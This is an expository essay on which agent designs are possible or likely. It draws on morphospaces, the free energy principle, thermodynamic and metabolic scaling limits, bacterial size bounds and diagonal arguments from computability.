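# Which agents are possible, which are likely, and why we see the ones we do

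## What the space of possible agents is, and the ways a region of it can be empty

An agent is a system that behaves as if it wants the world to be a certain way and acts with some competence to bring that about. By this definition, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a crow, a person, an ant colony and a chess program are all agents. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it leaves open whether anything inside the system deserves to be called a wish, and whether the system feels anything. What the agent seems to want can be an end state, such as checkmate, or a course of events, such as a body temperature that stays near 37 degrees for eighty years. On a generous reading, a lineage of organisms also counts, since over many generations it behaves as if it wanted to persist.

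People can describe far more agents than have ever existed. For example, we can describe a squirrel that cares only about keeping a prime number of acorns, but none exists. The space of possible agents is the set of all describable designs, with each design treated as a point defined by its properties. Some regions of the space are crowded, such as the region of small animals that look for food and run from danger, and others are empty. Biologists, philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers have each studied parts of the question of which agents are possible, which are likely, and why we see the ones we do, mostly using different terms.

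A generating process is whatever produces agents in a given setting, such as natural selection, an engineer, or the training procedure behind an AI system. A constraint is a factor that makes some designs impossible, unstable or very unlikely. No known generating process samples the space at random, so the agents around us are a poor guide to the whole space.

### Maps of minds and maps of shells

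The computer scientist and philosopher Aaron Sloman described a space of possible minds in a 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. According to the science writer Philip Ball (2022), Sloman wanted more systematic thinking about the vague notion of mind, informed by research on animals and computer systems. He rejected both the search for one major boundary between things with minds and things without, and the alternative of a smooth scale. In the passage that Mind Matters (2022) quotes, Sloman concluded that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy", because many separate discontinuities run through it.

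A standard example of this kind of discontinuity (not Sloman's) comes from computing. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot check whether brackets match in text nested to arbitrary depth. It can if it also has a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Gradual improvements to the original machine would never produce this ability, because a stack is a different kind of part.

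Sloman later distinguished two spaces. Design space contains the possible designs for behaving systems, and niche space contains the possible sets of requirements a design might have to meet. Researchers would then study the mapping between them. He expected no single right architecture, since different designs succeed in different niches, and he expected that comparing a design with a niche would yield a list of trade-offs more often than a yes or no. A design can therefore be called bad only relative to a particular niche.

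Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. He is mainly interested in how consciousness is distributed across this space. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, goes further by equating minds with software, and concludes from this that there are infinitely many minds. The space of agents is closely related to both of these spaces, but it includes ant colonies and lineages, which many people would hesitate to call minds, and it sets aside the question of consciousness.

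Meanwhile, biologists had been drawing maps with actual axes. The geneticist Sewall Wright had already imagined a space of all possible genetic combinations. According to *Network morphospace*, his main insight was that most of these combinations would have zero fitness, so living things could occupy only a small part of the space. In 1966 the palaeontologist David Raup similarly mapped the possible shapes of coiled shells, and his map remains the clearest example of the method.

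Raup started from the logarithmic spiral, a curve that keeps its shape as it grows. He used four parameters, which *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* lists as the shape of the curve that sweeps out the shell, the rate at which that curve expands, the overlap between successive whorls, and the position of the whorl relative to the axis. If the shape of the curve is fixed, three parameters remain, called W, D and T. W is the factor by which the radius grows with each full turn, so after two turns the radius is W² times its starting value. D describes how far the coil is from its axis, and T describes how fast it moves along the axis. When T is zero, the shell coils flat, like an ammonite's. Raising T produces a snail's shell, and raising W far enough makes the shell open out into something like a clam's.

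Every combination of the three numbers is a point in a cube, and a computer can draw the shell for each point. When Raup plotted real shells in the cube, most of it was empty. Solé points out in *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual* that if evolution could explore freely for millions of years, we would expect the cube to fill more or less evenly.

Biologists have disagreed ever since about why parts of the cube are empty. Some think that evolution can reach every part of it and that the shells in the empty parts would work badly. Others think that the way molluscs grow makes some shells hard to produce, whether or not they would work. According to Saunders, Work and Nikolaeva (2002), in *Shell Geometry in Paleozoic Ammonoids*, Raup studied ammonoids (the extinct group that includes the ammonites) and concluded that no single function explained where they fell in the space, and that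 they occupied a region that kept several problems small at once. The paper's own subtitle lists function, phylogeny, external factors and luck. Okabe and Yoshimura (2017), in *Optimal designs of mollusk shells from bivalves to snails*, are more confident. They added a parameter for how shell thickness scales with size and explained the observed shapes as the best use of shell material. They found that if thickness grew in strict proportion to everything else, the best shell would be coiled impossibly tightly.

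So even with three parameters, excellent fossils and sixty years of work, we cannot infer why a region is empty from its emptiness alone. The space of agents has many more dimensions and a far worse fossil record.

### Yudkowsky's diagram

*The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a 2008 essay by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, now on the site Read the Sequences, contains the best-known map of minds. The map is a sphere in which all human beings fit inside a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be much cleverer than humans but still recognisable as people. A wider volume holds the posthuman minds that transhuman minds might grow into, and the rest of the sphere is minds-in-general. The sphere sits inside a larger space of optimisation processes, with natural selection near the bottom.

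Yudkowsky used the diagram to argue against generalising about all possible minds. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, he argued, but "artificial intelligences" do not, and two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, the claim that "all minds do X" has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and the claim that "at least one mind does X" has as many chances to be true. He concluded that we should distrust the first kind of claim and expect the second to hold for almost any consistent property.

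The argument works well against people who imagine themselves in a machine's place and then claim to know what all machines would do. But it establishes less than the enormous number of bit strings suggests, because the strings are not independent trials. If a property follows from logic, or from what it takes to be a mind at all, then no mind lacks it, however many candidates there are. And even if at least one possible mind does X, we can't tell how often anyone will meet such a mind without knowing about the processes that produce minds and what obstructs those processes.

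### Three sources of constraint

In 2024 two researchers tentatively proposed sorting constraints on agents by source. The first source is the agent's need to persist. It has to stay separate enough from its surroundings to remain the same thing over time, but it cannot seal itself off because it needs food and information from them. The second is natural selection, which acts on populations whose members vary, pass on their traits, and survive or reproduce at different rates because of those traits. The third is reason. Once an agent can compare courses of action and predict their results, facts about consistent belief and sensible choice bear on what it does.

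When agents arise from lifeless matter without outside help, stability must come first, then selection, then reasoning. Selection needs a population of stable things to act on, and only selection can then produce a creature that reasons. An engineer doesn't have to follow this order, but the agent they build must still be stable.

The researchers argued that evolutionary pressures determine which computations a creature comes to perform, but not what follows from what. For example, seven and five made twelve before anything could count. This was their answer to a sceptic who might deny that reason belongs on the list, on the grounds that there may only be kinds of computation that proved useful in evolution. Their answer seems right, but a truth of arithmetic constrains an agent only to the extent that the agent's success depends on getting the sum right, which varies with circumstances.

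### Three recent maps

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, January 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to plot real systems on axes. It defines cognition as the capacity to sense, process and act on information, treats it as a matter of degree, and draws three separate spaces for it.

The first covers systems without neurons, with a few neural systems added to mark its edges. Its axes are spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development in building the system. It includes bacteria, protozoa, slime moulds, organoids (miniature organs grown in a laboratory) and xenobots (small living robots built from frog cells). The synthetic systems with basal cognition cluster in the corner where all three axes are low, and large volumes elsewhere are empty.

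Some of the most instructive points in this space are hybrids, such as a slime mould in a maze. On an open surface, the mould spreads irregularly towards food. In a maze, or on a network of channels laid out by an experimenter, it settles into short, well-connected paths. Solé and colleagues describe this with an equation that assigns a penalty to the flow along each channel. The penalty rises with the channel's length and with the square of the flow, and falls as the mould widens the tube, so the total is lowest when the flow runs through short, thick tubes. The walls produce these paths by restricting the mould's ordinary growth, even though nothing in the mould represents the problem and nothing in the walls hints at the answer. The added constraint moves the system into a region of the space that it did not otherwise occupy.

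The second space adds nervous systems and artificial agents. Its axes are individual agency, which here means the capacity to keep oneself in existence, complexity of interaction between agents, and computational complexity. Ants and termites are simple individuals that interact densely, while honeybees have more individual agency because single bees learn and remember more. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency.

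The third space contains pairs of humans and AI systems. Its axes are the AI's cognitive complexity, the degree of human feedback control, and the depth of exchange between the two, although the drawing's caption lists human cognitive complexity instead of feedback control. Solé and colleagues find three groups. In instrumental pairs, a person directs a simple machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. In co-operative pairs, both sides are complex and exchange is moderate or low, as when someone uses a language model as a collaborator. In integrated pairs, the two are so tightly coupled that they share perception and decision-making; many of these, such as advanced brain–computer interfaces, do not exist yet.

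The paper explains the gaps in two ways. It describes the empty regions of the first space as possible forms of cognition that neither evolution nor engineers have realised. Evolution has used a narrow set of workable designs, and laboratories favour familiar materials and timescales. In its closing discussion, however, the paper describes the gaps across all three spaces as reflections of deep constraints and trade-offs. Both explanations could be true of different gaps, but the maps cannot show which applies to which gap. The paper also states that the spaces are not metric. Systems are placed relative to one another, without units, so the width of a gap may not reflect how much the designs differ.

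One gap in the third space has a known explanation. The upper region, which combines high cognitive complexity with rich exchange in language, was largely empty for most of the history of computing, until large language models filled it. An observer in 1990 would have been wrong to conclude that a law of nature kept it empty.

### Why a region can be empty

The shells and the cognition spaces suggest four different reasons why a design might be missing.

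- The design is impossible. No agent wins every game of chess it plays, because two copies of it would each have to beat the other. A design ruled out by logic or physics is missing under every generating process, forever.
- The design is unstable. An animal that gave all its food to strangers could be born tomorrow, but it would soon starve, and the trait would go with it. Instability depends on surroundings: the same animal might do well in a zoo.
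- The design is unlikely to be produced. Natural selection did not assemble a chess computer out of silicon in some four billion years, though such a machine breaks no law and can run for decades. Engineers make them routinely. (Selection did produce the engineers, so even this case is less clean than it looks.)
- Nothing has reached the design yet. The route to it runs through something that has to exist first. Large language models needed fast computers and a vast store of digitised text, and before those existed the chance of producing one was nil.

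Only the first reason justifies saying "never", though in a small sample the third can be mistaken for it. A design with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt will almost certainly be absent after a thousand attempts and almost certainly present after ten million. A design is therefore "unlikely" only relative to a particular process and how long it has run, and a new process can make it likely.

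Absence is the extreme case of rarity, and a design can be rare for more than one reason. Its share of the agents that people observe depends on how often a process produces it, how often it then lasts long enough for someone to see it, and how often someone who could see it notices it. The share is the product of these three rates, divided by the sum of the same product over all designs. This formula is this report's own, and none of the works above uses it in this form.

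Take a space with two designs in it.

| | Share of the space | Share of what is produced | Chance of lasting | Chance of being noticed | Product of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 99% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Design B | 1% | 99% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.495 |

Design A fills nearly the whole space but makes up only 0.0005 / 0.4955, or about 0.1%, of what people observe. The calculation does not use the first column of figures.

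The odds at each stage show where agents of kind A disappear. If B is 99 times as likely as A to be produced, 5 times as likely to last and 2 times as likely to be noticed, observers will see 990 Bs for every A. But they cannot work back from that ratio to the odds at each stage. Suppose instead that a process produced A and B in equal numbers and observers noticed both equally well, but A lasted only one 990th as often as B. The observed ratio would be the same, and survival alone would explain it. A census of existing agents therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. Doing so requires evidence about the process itself, such as a record of its failures, and knowledge of what observers tend to miss.

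The simple product of the three factors describes only a single round. When agents reproduce, the factors are no longer independent, because the agents that survive produce the next generation. If A and B both produce offspring of their own kind, in proportion to their survivors, B's advantage grows fivefold with each generation, and after three more generations the odds are about 124,000 to 1.

### Does "most possible minds" mean anything?

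In the table, design A took up 99% of the space. That figure only makes sense given a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each region, and it is far from obvious that the space of agents has one.

If there are infinitely many minds, as Yampolskiy argues, they cannot all have equal shares. Shares above zero would add up to more than the whole, and shares of zero would add up to nothing. Limiting the length of the strings that describe minds makes the number finite, but giving each string equal weight still doesn't weight minds equally. Most strings of a trillion bits describe no mind, and many different strings describe the same mind. If a program of k bits ignores anything after it, one string in every 2ᵏ begins with that program. Counting every string equally therefore gives most weight to the designs with the shortest descriptions.

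Continuous properties have the same problem. Suppose Raup's W, the growth of the shell per turn, runs from 1 to 100. If equal steps in W count equally, about 9% of the possible shells have a W below 10. If equal ratios count equally, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as large as the step from 10 to 100, half of them do. Geometry alone does not settle which is correct. Ubukata also reports that specialists have come to reject Raup's assumption that his parameters were independent and all their combinations were possible, and that the axes of the cube are not truly at right angles, though Solé repeats that the three main parameters are algebraically independent. If volume means so little in the best-studied morphospace in biology, "most possible minds" has no fixed meaning on its own.

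We can avoid inventing a measure over designs by asking how often a given process produces each one. In *Morphological Evolution*, researchers evolved 594,000 robot bodies made of segments and branches, over 100 generations and 11 different mutation settings. The bodies occupied only 190 positions in the space of segment and branch numbers, and none had more than 16 segments or 12 branches. The researchers had created the first generation at random, and it already had more bushy bodies than long thin ones before selection had acted, so this unevenness came from the procedure that produced the bodies.

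*Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* makes the same point against biologists who ask why some animal forms do not exist. Infinitely many forms have never been observed, so the question makes sense only for a form that someone had reason to expect. A theory of how embryos develop can provide such a reason. Assuming that variation is equally likely in every direction would also provide one, but the paper rejects that assumption as untenable.

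If we weight possible agents by how often some process produces them, a claim about "most possible agents" becomes a claim about what that process produces. It can be true of natural selection on Earth and false of a particular training procedure. A claim about agents everywhere also requires knowing how common the different generating processes are, and for life, biologists have a sample of one. Claims of impossibility avoid this difficulty because an impossible design gets no weight under any measure, so they are the safest place to begin.

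## Limits from physics: boundaries, energy and size

It is generally agreed that an agent needs a boundary that lets food and information through, but not whether it follows that any system that lasts as a distinct thing must carry something like beliefs about the world outside it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has argued that this does follow. His free energy principle is the best-known attempt to derive the behaviour of agents from the physics of boundaries.

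### Markov blankets and the free energy principle

The principle borrows an idea from statistics. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the name Markov blanket to a set of variables that screens one part of a network off from another. Rain makes a road wet, and a wet road lengthens a car's braking distance. Once we know how wet the road is, finding out whether it rained tells us nothing more about the braking distance, so the wetness of the road is a blanket between the other two. In symbols, b is a blanket between x and y if

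p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b).

Friston sorts the states of a system and its surroundings into four kinds. Internal states lie inside the blanket and external states outside it. The blanket consists of sensory states, which internal states do not directly affect, and active states, which external states do not directly affect. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) gives the example of a bacterium, where the contents of the cell are internal, the surface of the membrane is sensory, and the protein filaments beneath it are active. For someone watching a moving object, the blanket could be the activity of the retina together with the movements of the eye, rather than an outer surface such as skin.

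The argument then has four steps.

1. Assume that the system has settled into a steady state, so that over the long run it spends most of its time in a few typical states. The surprisal of a state is −ln p, where p is its long-run probability. Fish are nearly always in water, so a fish on a lawn has a high surprisal.
2. Split the system's motion into two parts: f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ, where ℑ is surprisal and ∇ℑ points in the direction in which it rises fastest. The part with Γ runs downhill, back towards typical states, and offsets the random jolts that push the system away from them. The part with Q, called solenoidal flow, circulates without changing the surprisal, much as a planet goes round its orbit.
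3. Bring in the blanket. For each blanket state there is an average internal state, and there is also a probability distribution over what is going on outside. We can therefore pair average internal states with distributions over external states, and read each internal state as a belief about the outside.
4. Define the free energy F as the surprisal plus D, where D measures how far that belief is from the correct distribution given the blanket state. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprisal. If D is the same everywhere, then moving downhill on surprisal is also moving downhill on F, and statisticians reduce F when they carry out approximate Bayesian inference (updating beliefs on evidence by the rules of probability).

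Friston and his co-authors conclude that anything that reaches this kind of steady state "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". Since active states move downhill too, the same interpretation applies to action. If the argument is sound, it constrains all possible agents, because nothing could last without internal states that track its surroundings.

### Does a boundary guarantee a blanket?

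Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that papers on the principle had used two definitions of a blanket. The causal definition requires that the inside and the outside never act on each other directly. The statistical definition requires that they be independent given the blanket's present state. They constructed some small systems that satisfy only the causal definition and others that satisfy only the statistical one.

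A house shows how a boundary can meet the causal definition without being a Markov blanket. The weather warms a wall, and the wall warms a room. Heat reaches the room only through the wall, so the causal definition holds. But the room's temperature also depends on how warm the wall was an hour ago, and the present weather is a clue to that. Suppose all three temperatures drift back to their averages at the same rate, random jolts of equal size disturb them, and each link is as strong as the drift. Given the wall's present temperature, the weather and the room still have a correlation of about −0.04, but a Markov blanket requires it to be zero.

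Biehl and his co-authors also criticised later steps of the argument. In Friston's original version, the belief depends only on the internal states, and they showed by counterexample that a suitable belief need not exist. Where one does exist, D can be arbitrarily large, so the "belief" can be very wrong. Later versions tie the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket. But that state is computed from the blanket, so it isn't clear why the belief should be attributed to the interior. Biehl and his co-authors left open whether the theory could be repaired, and they exempted work that simply assumes an agent that minimises free energy and then models its behaviour.

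In their reply, Friston and colleagues accepted that neither definition implies the other and restricted the principle to systems that satisfy both. They argued that the size of D does not matter as long as D is roughly constant, but granted that nothing guarantees this. They also said that the inference appears only on average, in the way that researchers average a brain's response over many repetitions of a stimulus. The mathematics was unfinished at the time. According to *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by a former student of Friston's, the principle had begun as a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations, although a decade of work had brought such foundations closer.

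Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how many systems the restricted principle still covers. They studied linear systems with weak links, the simplest that can have a cycle of perception and action, and found that both the blanket and the required limits on solenoidal flow hold only in a narrow range of cases. Removing the unwanted flows generally required influences between the parts to be symmetric, so that the environment acts on the agent exactly as the agent acts on the environment. Living things lack this symmetry. Cell membranes, for instance, have different inner and outer faces, and an organism takes in different things from what it gives out.

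Their second objection would apply even if every system had a blanket. The principle describes an average flow, the mean direction of change over all the occasions on which the blanket is in a given state, but what an actual system does next depends on its history. Aguilera and colleagues gave a two-variable example in which the system spirals in towards a central point while the average flow suggests that one variable is moving away from it. They compared this to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, which is very little help in predicting what any particular animal will do next.

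Three replies followed. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, argued that the critics had misread the relation between surprisal and free energy, but said the critique had improved everyone's understanding of the theory. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted most of the derivations on the points he discussed. He conjectured that a version of the principle about whole histories, rather than momentary states, would avoid the problem.

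*Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) is the most useful reply, at least for the question of which agents are likely. Heins and Da Costa agreed that missing causal links do not guarantee a blanket, and derived the exact conditions under which they do. They then asked what it means to call systems with blankets rare, since that depends on which systems we expect to come across. If the parts of real systems mostly affect their neighbours, then in a large system the terms that spoil a blanket vanish with high probability. This is the problem of measure again, because systems with blankets could be rare among all linear systems but common among those found in nature. Heins and Da Costa left it to future work to check whether realistic models have this local structure.

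Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) made a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Pearl's blankets are features of a model. If you add a variable to the model of the wet road, such as the state of the car's tyres, a different set of variables may form the blanket, although nothing on the road has changed. Friston's blankets are supposed to be real boundaries between an organism and its world. Bruineberg and colleagues argued that the mathematics of Pearl's blankets cannot establish such boundaries without further philosophical assumptions, and that the literature confuses a scientist making inferences with a model with an organism making inferences inside one. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) answered that the principle is openly a theory about modelling, so it is a mistake to accuse it of confusing the map with the territory. This answer defends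 the mathematics but gives up the claim that made the principle exciting, because if the inference belongs to the description, describing a bacterium this way doesn't show that it has beliefs.

The principle currently does little to constrain agents, and we can't use it to work out which designs are missing. On a broad reading, it covers anything with a steady state and a boundary, including things nobody would call agents. A strict reading limits it to systems that meet its conditions, but a system that fails them can still last, as the house does.

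### The energy cost of staying in order

Thermodynamics does rule designs out. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we know about a system. According to Solé, Kempes and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, repair lowers entropy because it takes a large set of damaged states to a much smaller set of working ones. Growth lowers it as well, since a ribosome (the cell's machine for making protein) strings loose components into an ordered chain. The second law of thermodynamics requires total entropy to rise:

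ΔS(total) = ΔS(system) + ΔS(environment) > 0.

An organism that lowers its own entropy must raise the entropy outside by more than that amount. Nearly all life on Earth does this by taking in energy and releasing it as heat. No generating process can produce an agent that repairs itself forever without using anything up.

The law applies to each chemical reaction as well as to the yearly total. A cell can't drive a reaction that needs free energy with an unconnected reaction that releases it. It has to link the two, which it does with carrier molecules, above all ATP, that one reaction charges and another discharges. These carriers let a cell build protein in a place where there is no food, and stores such as glycogen supply it with energy overnight. The biophysicist Harold Morowitz pointed out a further consequence for the chemistry. If a network of reactions keeps running while the amount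 of each substance stays constant, a chain of reactions that turns substance 1 into 2 and 2 into 3 must eventually lead back to 1. So any metabolism in a steady state must contain cycles, wherever it arose.

A system can keep its shape by exporting entropy without being an agent. A hurricane does this, and it too has a cycle. Solé, Kempes and their co-authors see two differences between hurricanes and organisms. First, organisms use their cycles to assemble complex molecules, which no other known structure of this kind does, apart from a few laboratory systems. Second, an organism builds its own boundary and carries its own reserves, whereas a hurricane lasts only while the sea and air around it stay suitable. They also caution that slow reactions or awkward routes of assembly may limit organisms well before energy does.

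### The cost and the use of information

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure takes the memory from two possible states to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At body temperature the minimum heat is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bérut and colleagues tested this limit in 2012 with a microscopic bead that a laser held in one of two positions. As they erased the bead's position more and more slowly, the average heat released approached the limit.

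This rules out a design that troubled physicists for a century. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, that watches the molecules in a gas and lets only the fast ones through a door, creating a usable temperature difference without doing any work. Such an agent would never need food. But it has to remember what it saw. One bit of information about a single molecule's position yields at most kT ln 2 of work, and erasing that bit to reuse the memory takes at least as much. The demon can therefore gain energy only until its memory is full.

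For ordinary organisms the bound is usually far away. Breaking down one molecule of ATP in a cell releases enough energy to erase nearly 30 bits at the theoretical minimum. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) calculated that cells choose each amino acid in a protein at roughly ten times the minimum cost, which is several orders of magnitude better than the best supercomputers of the time. Landauer's bound also concerns erasure, not computation as such. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can in principle compute while keeping enough of a record to run backwards, and so put off the charge. (Other limits on computation come from logic, and would hold under any physics.)

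A bit of information can also help a system gain far more energy than erasing the bit requires. Burning one molecule of glucose releases about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, enough to erase some 1,600 bits at the theoretical minimum energy per bit. *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) builds on this kind of benefit to define meaningful information as the information about its environment that a system needs to go on existing.

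Their test is to imagine scrambling the actual correlations between the system and its surroundings, while leaving everything else about both unchanged, and to work out how well the system would then persist up to some later time. They measure persistence by how low the system's entropy is at that time, since a living bird can be in vastly fewer arrangements than a decayed one. If scrambling makes no difference to persistence, the information was meaningless to the system. Otherwise, the meaningful information is the smallest part of the correlation that would preserve the original level of persistence.

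If a jay has hidden its winter food under one of eight equally likely stones, its memory of which stone carries three bits. Its memory might also carry five bits about the pattern of lichen on a cliff. Scrambling those five bits would not affect the jay's survival, but scrambling the other three would starve it, so only three of the eight bits are meaningful. A rock rightly counts as having no meaningful information, because although it lasts for ages, it would last just as long with its correlations scrambled. The amount of meaningful information depends on the period we choose, since knowing where its winter food is doesn't help a jay survive the next ten minutes. Low entropy is also an imperfect proxy for survival. A frozen corpse has low entropy too, and a healthy animal that can live in many different ways has somewhat higher entropy than one that can live in only one.

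### Kleiber's law

So far the limits have excluded extreme designs, such as sealed systems that repair themselves and demons that take in no energy. Physical limits on size come closer to explaining which ordinary organisms exist.

In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber compared the resting energy use of mammals and birds and found that it rises more slowly than body mass. His law is usually written B = aM^(3/4), where B is the metabolic rate, M is the mass and a is a constant. A mammal 10,000 times heavier than another uses about 1,000 times as much energy. A 25-gram mouse uses about 0.2 watts at rest and a 250-kilogram animal about 210 watts, so the larger animal uses about a tenth as much energy per gram.

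West, Brown and Enquist (1997), in *A general model for the origin of allometric scaling laws in biology*, tried to derive the exponent from plumbing. They assumed that blood vessels branch so as to reach every part of the body, that capillaries are the same size in all mammals, and that evolution has minimised the energy the heart spends on pumping. In simplified form, with C for the number of capillaries, the derivation goes like this:

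- Each capillary supplies a fixed amount, so the metabolic rate is proportional to C.
- If each vessel splits into n branches and the branches fill the body evenly, each vessel is n^(1/3) times as long as its branches. Over the whole network, the aorta is C^(1/3) times as long as a capillary.
- Pumping is cheapest when the total cross-section stays the same at each split, so the aorta's cross-section is proportional to C.
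- The aorta's volume is then proportional to C × C^(1/3) = C^(4/3). The large vessels hold most of the blood, so the total volume of blood grows in the same way.
- Blood volume is proportional to body mass. So M is proportional to C^(4/3), and the metabolic rate is proportional to M^(3/4).

Both the law and its derivation are disputed. White and Seymour (2003) corrected the mammal data for body temperature, left out groups whose digestion makes a true resting state hard to measure, and got an exponent of about 2/3. This is the expected value if heat loss through the skin determined metabolic rate, and it would reduce the factor of 1,000 to about 460. Kolokotrones and colleagues (2010) found that no single exponent fits, because the line on a logarithmic plot curves upwards. The theoretical model gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large network, and Savage, Deeds and Fontana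 (2008) calculated that it gives about 0.81 for animals of realistic size. Kozłowski and Konarzewski (2004) argued that the model contradicts itself, but its originators rejected this criticism.

We can explain why some animals don't exist without settling the exponent. All the disputed values are below one, so under any of them a large mammal burns less energy per gram than a mouse. A 250-kilogram mammal that burned energy at the mouse's rate per gram would produce 10,000 times the mouse's heat but have only about 460 times the skin to lose it through, so each square centimetre would have to shed over 20 times as much.

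### The smallest and largest bacteria

Bacteria have no branching vessels, and Kleiber's law does not describe them. DeLong and colleagues (2010) found that the metabolic rate of bacteria rises faster than their mass. But other constraints do apply to bacteria, and biologists have used them to make the kind of calculation a theory of missing agents needs. They worked out which possible bacteria should not exist, then checked whether any do.

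In *Evolutionary tradeoffs in cellular composition across diverse bacteria*, Kempes and colleagues (2016) collected measurements of what bacteria of different sizes contain, fitted trends to them, and asked at what cell sizes the contents would no longer fit.

The space DNA takes up limits how small a cell can be. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, has a volume of about 10⁻¹⁸ cubic metres and about 4.6 million base pairs of DNA. Each pair takes up roughly a cubic nanometre, so the DNA fills only about half of one per cent of the cell. Smaller bacteria have smaller genomes, but genome size falls only as roughly the fifth root of cell volume. A cell a thousand times smaller than *E. coli* would have a genome about a quarter as large, which would need about 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ cubic metres, more than the cell's entire volume of 10⁻²¹. Proteins need room as well, so the practical limit is somewhat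 higher. The smallest cells that Luef and colleagues (2015) found in groundwater had volumes of about 9 × 10⁻²¹ cubic metres, close to the limit but above it.

At the large end the problem is ribosomes, which must make all the cell's proteins, including the protein in new ribosomes. Suppose that a cell grows at a rate g, has R ribosomes with l amino acids each, and has P amino acids in its other proteins. Each ribosome adds v amino acids per second. Growth requires g(P + lR) amino acids per second and the ribosomes supply vR, so

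R = gP / (v − gl).

As the growth rate g approaches v/l, the required number of ribosomes goes to infinity. A bacterial ribosome contains about 7,400 amino acids (l) and adds about 20 per second (v), so it takes about six minutes to make the protein for another ribosome, and no bacterium can double much faster than that. The fastest known, *Vibrio natriegens*, takes a little under ten minutes. In the data that Kempes and his co-authors used, larger bacteria grow faster. If we extend that trend, ribosomes take up a growing share of the cell until they fill it at a volume of about 10⁻¹⁵ cubic metres.

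The agreement with real bacteria is impressive, but it would be more so if the limits came from first principles. The calculation takes trends from existing bacteria and extends them to the point where they break down. It explains why a bacterium that follows the trends must lie between the limits, but not why bacteria follow the trends.

Some bacteria exceed the upper limit. *Thiomargarita namibiensis*, which lives in the seabed off Namibia, can reach three quarters of a millimetre across. A sphere of that size has a volume of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ cubic metres, some 220,000 times the limit. Most of the cell is a bag of liquid that stores nitrate, with the living material in a thin layer around it. The bag explains only part of the excess, because if it takes up 98% of the volume, the remaining layer is still more than 4,000 times too large.

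A bacterium can also avoid this limit by growing slowly, as *Thiomargarita* does. In the formula, the number of ribosomes needed for a given amount of protein depends on the growth rate, and size matters only because larger bacteria usually grow faster. When g is small, R is close to gP/v, and a modest share of ribosomes is enough for a cell of any size.

A giant cell also has a transport problem, since molecules spread slowly over long distances. A protein drifting at a typical rate for the inside of a bacterium crosses a micrometre in a fraction of a second but takes almost three weeks to cross a centimetre. *Thiomargarita magnifica*, which Volland and colleagues described in 2022, is about a centimetre long. It too has a large bag of liquid, and it keeps hundreds of thousands of copies of its genome, together with ribosomes, in small compartments spread along its length, so it makes its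 proteins close to where it needs them.

There are exceptions at the small end too, because the lower size limit assumes a bacterium that has to support itself. *Nasuia deltocephalinicola*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of leafhoppers, has only about 112,000 base pairs because its host supplies much of what the missing genes would have provided. A cell at the lower limit could hold several copies of this genome.

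Each of these organisms breaks an assumption behind the calculations: that living material fills the cell, that growth speeds up with size, that one or a few genomes serve the whole cell, or that the cell lives alone. None of them shows that the calculations were wrong. A survey of ordinary bacteria would have supported the claim that no bacterium can be longer than a millimetre, which is false. A true version of the claim has to state the assumptions. Before treating any such limit as a limit on agents in general, we would have to show that every workable design shares its assumptions. The second law is one of the few constraints for which anyone has come close to showing this.

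## Agents that logic and computation rule out

Many of the limits that logic places on agents come from the diagonal argument, which takes a supposedly perfect agent and uses it as a component of an opponent that defeats it.

### A predictor and a contrarian

Suppose a program predicts whether a robot will turn left or right, and the robot reads the prediction before it moves. The robot's move can depend on what it reads in only four ways.

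| Robot's rule | Move after reading "left" | Move after reading "right" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | left | left | "left" |
| Always right | right | right | "right" |
| Obey | left | right | both |
| Defy | right | left | none |

The defiant robot makes both predictions false, so improving the program can't help. Building such a robot takes only a line or two of code, so no program can correctly predict every agent that reads its output. But each of the other rules leaves at least one correct prediction, so reading a prediction doesn't always make it false.

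Keeping the prediction secret doesn't work if the robot has a copy of the program, because the robot can run the copy and do the opposite of what it predicts. If the program predicts by simulating the robot, it ends up simulating a robot that is simulating the program, and neither finishes. Alan Turing used a similar construction in 1936 to show that no program can determine whether any given program will eventually stop.

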